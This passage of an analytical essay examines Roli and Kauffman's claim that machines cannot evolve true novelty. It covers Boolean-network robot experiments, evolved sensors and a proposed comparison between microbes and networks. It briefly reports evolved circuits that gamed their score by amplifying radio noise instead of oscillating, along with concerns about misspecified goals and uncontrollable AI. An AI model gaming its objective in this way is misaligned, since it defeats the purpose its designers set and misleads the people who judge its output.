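The points about agency and creativity repeat the 2022 argument and are only as strong as it is. The other three describe robots as engineers build them now. Roli and Kauffman partly concede this by saying that the gap cannot be bridged "at least in practice". They think robots made of biological material might be able to build their own sensors and actuators, and perhaps achieve true innovation. However, they question whether people should want this technology.

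Roli and Kauffman also accept that a robot can find an affordance by accident. For example, a collision might dent its chassis in a way that helps it detect places to recharge. They argue that the robot can benefit from this in the long run only if its descendants inherit the dent, or if it can name the dent and use it explicitly. Both options raise the symbol grounding problem, the question of how a symbol gets its meaning from things in the world. Roli and Kauffman believe that only agency can solve it.

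The robot may not need to represent the dent, however. In the fault experiments by Baldini, Braccini and Roli, a slow wheel helped robots get around the arena, and trial and error could favour couplings that worked well with it, although nothing in the network represented "slow wheel". Inheritance is a more serious obstacle, because a copy built from the original plans would have no dent. But animals don't normally inherit their parents' scars either. In both cases, selection can spread a useful accidental feature only if it arises again through a change in the instructions for building the body.

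### Machines that improvise

*Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) describes a robot that looks for a substitute when it lacks the usual tool. It uses camera images to build a simulation, changes the physical properties of the simulated objects and repeats the task with each version. The robot thereby learns which properties matter and which tools its body can handle. With the engine block, it would blunt the corner in simulation and check whether the coconut still breaks. It could then learn that "hard and sharp" matters, a step that the coconut example leaves to luck.

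*VLMgineer* (2025) describes a system that designs new tools for robots. When a robot cannot do a task unaided, a model trained on images and text proposes a tool and a way to use it. An evolutionary search in simulation then refines the tool's shape and the robot's movements. On a set of everyday tasks, the results were better than both existing human-made tools and designs the model produced from human specifications.

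These systems find uses that no programmer listed, which is strong evidence against the second premise in its ordinary sense. Defenders can reasonably answer that people chose the tasks, that the simulator determines which properties the robot can vary, and that a model trained on material from the web has seen many examples of human improvisation. Jaeger argues that whatever a language model detects was already in its data. In his view, the model operates in a "small world" where every problem is well defined, while organisms live in a large one where information is scarce and misleading. *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* calls creative tool use an open problem and notes that image-and-text models often suggest tools that a robot cannot physically use.

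Mathematics is a more awkward case for Roli and colleagues, because they use it as an example of creativity that goes beyond algorithms. They quote Andrew Wiles, who compared proving Fermat's last theorem to stumbling through a series of dark rooms and finding the light switch in each, and they argue that such insights are not algorithmic. AI has since proved famous open conjectures. If defenders class these proofs as searches in a formal space with fixed axioms and rules, they concede that search can achieve at least some of what Roli and colleagues attributed to insight, and mathematics no longer supports their case.

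Evidence from less formal work is more favorable to the argument. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found that models reused existing ideas in research tasks. This is the sort of weakness to expect if the argument is correct, but it could be temporary.

Roli and colleagues anticipate the objection that nobody may be able to tell true agency from a good imitation. They reply that their theory explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves as well as how they pursue goals, though they acknowledge that these basic abilities have yet to be tested in the laboratory. This is a good defence of organismal agency as a theory of life, but it gives little guidance on which tasks a machine will fail.

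### Roli on the dangers of AI

Roli and colleagues consider fears that general AI will threaten humanity's existence "greatly exaggerated", because no algorithmic machine will want anything, including to replace people. Kauffman and Roli likewise write that "robots will not replace us". This argument addresses only the risk from machines that would act on their own wishes, but a machine can also do harm by pursuing a goal that people specified badly.

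Roli and colleagues call rules for the use of AI urgent and necessary. They worry more about Facebook than about a hostile AI like Skynet in the *Terminator* films, because they think the main danger is that narrow algorithms are changing society and weakening people's control over their own lives.

They also worry about computers and robots built from living cells, which might escape the limits of algorithms. They argue that a general AI that chose its own goals would by definition not share human interests, and that people might be unable to control it.

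## Robots with their own goals and sensors, and the proposed test

Roli and Kauffman think that robots cannot evolve as organisms do unless they have goals of their own and can build their own sensors. Researchers at Bologna have since worked on both problems.

### Homeostasis instead of a task

In *Sensory–Motor Loop Adaptation in Boolean Network Robots* (2024), Braccini, Gardinazzi and colleagues replaced the task score with homeostasis, the ability to keep essential internal variables within their working range. They argue that a designer may not know in advance what will be good for a robot in an emergency, such as a search after an earthquake, but staying in working order is useful whatever the task.

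The robot in this experiment is a random Boolean network of 100 nodes with three inputs each, and it has no body. Its environment is another random network, with 50 nodes and a bias of 0.21. Three of the robot's nodes are sensors, and each receives the state of one node of the environment, called a feature. Three are effectors, and each sets the state of one feature. Three more are essential nodes, whose activity represents the robot's health. These groups have no direct connections to each other, so signals between them have to pass through the rest of the network. The environment updates ten times for each update of the robot, which gives the environment time to settle after the robot acts.

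The researchers first run the robot without an environment and record how often each essential node is on. These averages are its ideal profile. One robot's essential nodes were on 20, 20 and 0 per cent of the time, which gives a profile of (0.2, 0.2, 0). Suppose that in a new environment they are on 60, 50 and 0 per cent of the time. The distance from the ideal is then

D = √((0.6 − 0.2)² + (0.5 − 0.2)² + (0 − 0)²) = 0.5.

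The researchers average this distance over many short periods. The robot then changes how it acts on the environment, starts again from the same state, and keeps the change if D does not rise. Its recovery is the share of the original distance it removes, so a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 is a recovery of 0.8. The sensors never move, so the robot can improve what it receives from the environment only by acting on it.

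The researchers compared three strategies, with ten environments for each robot. The mean recovery was:

| What the robot could change | Ordered | Critical | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its effector nodes | 0 | 0.075 | 0.196 |
| The features they act on | 0 | 0.131 | 0.264 |
| Both | 0 | 0.194 | 0.308 |

Some solutions were indirect. One critical robot held its effectors constant, and the environment turned this steady action into an oscillating signal that brought the essential nodes close to their profile. Other robots achieved a similar effect with an oscillating action.

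### Which networks recovered best?

Chaotic networks did better than critical ones with every strategy. Braccini and colleagues nevertheless conclude that critical networks are the most suited to adaptation. They base this on a larger experiment with 500 networks of each kind, in which the robots could change both their effector nodes and the features. Of the critical networks, 266 improved, 173 were disturbed without improving, and 61 were undisturbed. All the chaotic networks were disturbed, and all improved. The mean recovery was 0.382 for the critical networks that improved and 0.310 for the chaotic ones.

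This is like comparing the marks of only the students who passed in one class with everyone's marks in another. If the other 234 critical networks count as zero, the critical mean falls to 266 × 0.382 / 500, or about 0.20. Leaving out the 61 undisturbed networks, which had nothing to recover from, raises it only to 0.23. A fairer comparison would use the best 266 networks from each group.

The variety among the critical networks better supports the researchers' case. The best critical network recovered completely, while the best chaotic one reached only 0.658. Critical networks are therefore the better choice for a designer who can try hundreds and keep the best, though a chaotic network would be better if the designer had to use the first one tried.

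Recovery is also an odd measure of homeostasis, because a network that the environment never disturbs scores nothing, even though its essential nodes have stayed in their ideal state. That probably explains the zeros for ordered networks, which may have been the most stable of all, since disturbances tend to die out in them.

### Whose goal is it?

The researchers describe successful adaptation as "sense-making", because the robot selects the features that matter to its survival and learns how to act on them. The description has some merit, since nobody rewarded a particular behaviour and the ideal profile came from the network's own activity.

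But the experimenters chose the three essential nodes, decided that the nodes' activity in isolation was ideal, and fixed the list of 50 features. If no two effectors share a node or a feature, there are at most about 16 billion ways to connect them, far fewer than in the earlier re-coupling experiments. People also supplied the objective function, homeostasis, though it is more general than a score for avoiding obstacles.

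"Survival" is also misleading here, because a robot whose essential nodes stray from their profile keeps running, whereas a bacterium that loses control of its internal chemistry dies. Organismal agency requires goals that arise from self-maintenance, and the robot's goal doesn't. The researchers suggest that the essential variables of a physical micro-robot could include its energy. This would be more like survival, because a robot with a flat battery stops, but it still wouldn't rebuild its own parts.

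Baldini suggests generating the objective function automatically, using only what the robot can perceive and do. A large language model might write one from a plain-language description, but Baldini doubts that this would work well. A person would still have to supply the description, so the robot would be pursuing someone else's goal, with less help from a programmer.

### Devices that build their own sensors

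Peter Cariani (1990), in *Adaptive connection to the world through self-organizing sensors and effectors*, surveyed adaptive devices and presented a new class that constructs its own sensors and effectors. In their 2020 paper, Braccini and colleagues summarise Cariani's classification:

- **Non-adaptive devices** cannot change their internal structure in response to experience.
- **Adaptive computational devices** can change how they turn inputs into outputs, but the inputs and outputs themselves are fixed.
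- **Structurally adaptive devices** can build new hardware, including sensors and effectors.

Cariani considers structural adaptation necessary for "epistemic autonomy", in which a device develops its own view of what is relevant in the world. A device with fixed sensors can only reinterpret the information its designer chose to give it.

The first Boolean network robot was non-adaptive after training. The robots that re-couple their sensors are adaptive computational devices. Re-coupling changes only where a sensor's reading goes, so a robot with 24 proximity sensors cannot detect sound however it connects them. The homeostatic robot can move its effectors to different features, which is slightly more like acquiring a new effector, but the experimenters had listed all of those features.

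### An ear and a radio

Gordon Pask's chemical device is an early example of structural adaptation. Bird and Di Paolo, in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, describe a dish of ferrous sulphate solution containing several platinum electrodes. When current flows between two electrodes, iron comes out of the solution and forms a thread. The thread conducts electricity better than the liquid, so it draws more current and keeps growing. Threads that carry no current tend to dissolve. Pask limited the total current, so the threads competed for it.

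One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and a fellow cyberneticist, Stafford Beer, lowered a microphone from a window to pick up the traffic noise in Baker Street, London. They rewarded the device with extra current when it responded to sound. The current allowed more growth but did not specify its form, and the device began to grow sensitive to sound. In a paper for a symposium in November 1958, Pask described threads that responded to a 50-hertz tone and, after more training, could distinguish it from a 100-hertz tone. He also grew threads that responded to magnetism and to differences in acidity.

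The evidence for this is weak. Beer could not remember exactly how he and Pask had rewarded the device, and Bird and Di Paolo knew of no independent replication. If the reports are accurate, the device built a sensor that nobody had designed. However, Pask and Beer set its goal, which was to respond to sound.

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a better-documented example. An evolutionary algorithm on an ordinary computer designed circuits of ten transistors, connected through a board of programmable switches. The computer tested every circuit in hardware instead of simulating it. The circuits were meant to oscillate steadily at 25 kilohertz, and ten of the 20 runs succeeded.

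Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily, because the score rewarded a strong output even when the output was noise. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, with tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial. Some of the circuits that did oscillate stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

The radio is a problem for Roli and Kauffman's claim that machines can perceive only what their designers considered relevant. An algorithm with a fixed score and no goal of its own found a sensor that nobody had planned, because the physical parts had properties that the designers had not taken into account.

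Bird and Layzell do agree with Roli and Kauffman about simulations. An experimenter has to program how each stimulus affects each sensor and will leave out whatever seems irrelevant. A simulated circuit could not have picked up the computers' signals unless someone had included radio waves in the simulation.

*Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) is more optimistic. If a virtual world contains several kinds of phenomena, and some of its components respond to more than one, organisms can evolve sensors beyond those the designer programmed. For example, if a simulated material bends in the light, an organism could evolve to place it against a touch sensor and so detect light. That would be a new sensor in the ordinary sense, but the designer would already have programmed the light, the material and the touch sensor, so the combination would lie within the original possibility space.

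### The metasensor

Braccini (2024), in *Metasensor*, proposes a way to give new senses to a robot already in use without changing its controller. A metasensor is an extra layer between the robot and its environment. It has its own physical sensors and an adaptable network, such as a Boolean network, which converts their readings into signals for the robot's existing sensors.

Suppose a robot has only light sensors and now must find the source of a sound. Its metasensor could combine a microphone with a lamp that shines on the light sensors. Trial and error could then find a pattern of flashes that makes the robot drive towards the sound. Because the network has a memory, the flashes could depend on earlier sounds as well as the current one. Braccini recommends sensors that respond to as wide a range of signals as possible, such as one that detects electric fields from 10 megahertz to 26.5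 gigahertz.

The metasensor was untested when Braccini published the proposal. As described, it would still be an adaptive computational device, because people would choose its physical sensors and the search would change only how the network interprets them. Braccini regards the evolution of sensors as a matter of degree and suggests using physical metasensors to investigate whether robots can go beyond new combinations of existing elements. The evolved radio is a reason to think they could, if the search can alter the hardware as well as the interpretation.

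### Microbes against Boolean networks

In 2022, Roli and Kauffman proposed an experiment to assess the gap between natural and artificial evolution. The natural half would use a mixed community of microbes, such as bacteria and fungi. One species' waste can become another's food, so a change in one species may create an opportunity for others. Researchers would grow several samples of the same community in separate, identical bioreactors. They would track the species, genes, proteins and products of metabolism in each to see whether the communities stayed alike or diverged.

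The artificial half would use populations of Boolean networks. Each network would have a "genetic" description of its connections, rules and links to other networks. Through these links, one network could overwrite the state of a node in another. Selection would depend on the values of essential variables, much as in the later homeostasis experiment. Each population would start with many identical copies of several kinds of network. The researchers would run the experiment several times, group the final descriptions by similarity, and compare the results.

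To measure similarity, Roli and Kauffman suggest the Normalized Compression Distance. A compression program shortens a file by exploiting patterns in it, so two similar descriptions take up less space when it compresses them together. If C(x) and C(y) are the compressed sizes of two descriptions, and C(xy) is the compressed size of both joined into one file, the distance is

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

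Suppose each description compresses to 1,000 bytes. If the joined file compresses to 1,050 bytes, the distance is 0.05 and the descriptions are almost the same. If it compresses to 1,950 bytes, the distance is 0.95 and they have very little in common.

The method works on any kind of data without anyone having to choose the relevant features beforehand. But it compares descriptions rather than behaviour. Renumbering a network's nodes changes its description even though the network behaves the same. Changing a single rule can transform the network's behaviour while barely altering the distance.

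### What result would count against them?

Roli and Kauffman do not say how the test's results would bear on their view. If the microbes diverged and the Boolean networks did not, the result would fit their view, but the microbes would also have far more genes and ways of interacting, so a larger simulation might diverge too. If the Boolean networks diverged just as much, Roli and Kauffman could reply that the networks had merely explored different parts of a fixed space.

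That reply would be correct, because a closed simulation can easily produce diversity. The network in the first robot had 160 entries in its rule tables. If two computers start with identical copies and keep flipping entries at random, without selection, the copies will eventually differ in about 80 entries on average. Both will still be in the original space of 2^160 networks. Similarity between replicas would not rule out novelty either, since birds and bats evolved wings separately and flight was new to both lineages.

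Roli and Kauffman say that the microbial half of the test could identify new functions of existing proteins, which is close to what they mean by a new affordance. Their plan for the Boolean networks has no clear equivalent. A better test would check whether new functions kept appearing in both halves. If they kept appearing in the networks for as long as in the microbes, that would be evidence against the idea that artificial evolution soon runs out of novelty. It could not refute the stricter claim that a simulation never leaves its possibility space, because that claim is true by definition.

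López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, offer one way to measure continuing novelty. Their score, Ω, is zero if a network settles into a single repeating cycle or keeps changing without ever repeating. It rises when a network moves between several long-lasting cycles. At each level of connectivity, they ran 1,000 networks of 100 nodes for a million steps each.

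Ordinary Boolean networks scored close to zero because each one settled into a single cycle. Networks that occasionally switched between sets of rules did much better, at least when all the nodes updated together and had relatively few inputs. The advantage disappeared when López-Díaz and colleagues instead updated random groups of nodes and made the number of inputs more uneven. They acknowledge that their method fixes the nodes and possible states in advance, so it cannot capture a change in the possibility space itself.

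### Has anyone run the test?

Apparently, no one has run the proposed comparison. A search of preprints from July 2022 to December 2026 found no examples, though it could have missed work published elsewhere. Baldini's 2026 thesis does not mention the comparison among its current or planned projects.

Other experiments cover parts of the artificial half. Baldini describes a study with Braccini and Roli in which coupled Boolean networks represented cells in living tissue. The networks' collective behaviour tended towards criticality whether the individual networks were ordered, critical or chaotic. The study examined how the networks interact but did not examine how they evolve.

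*Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity* (2023) describes evolution in 150 populations of Boolean networks, but selection favoured success at fixed logic tasks. It also indicates how much computing this requires. Each evolutionary step involved running several hundred networks per population through several hundred patterns of noise, from tens of inputs. With 300 networks, 300 patterns and 30 inputs, that comes to 2.7 million runs per population per step.

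In 2022, Roli and Kauffman considered the simulated version feasible but thought a version with physical robots faced "too many technological obstacles". One obstacle is time, because testing 100 robots one at a time for 80 seconds each over 1,000 generations would take about 93 days, plus the time to build them. The robots' bodies, sensors and motors would also have to evolve.

OODA Loop, a technology news site, describes a project called ARE that has made some progress towards this by 3D-printing robot bodies and fitting them with modular "organs" that contain sensors and actuators. Evolution can vary the body and the arrangement of the organs, but cannot produce a kind of sensor that is not among the modules. Roli and Kauffman thought robots made of biological material might be the way to run a physical version of the test.
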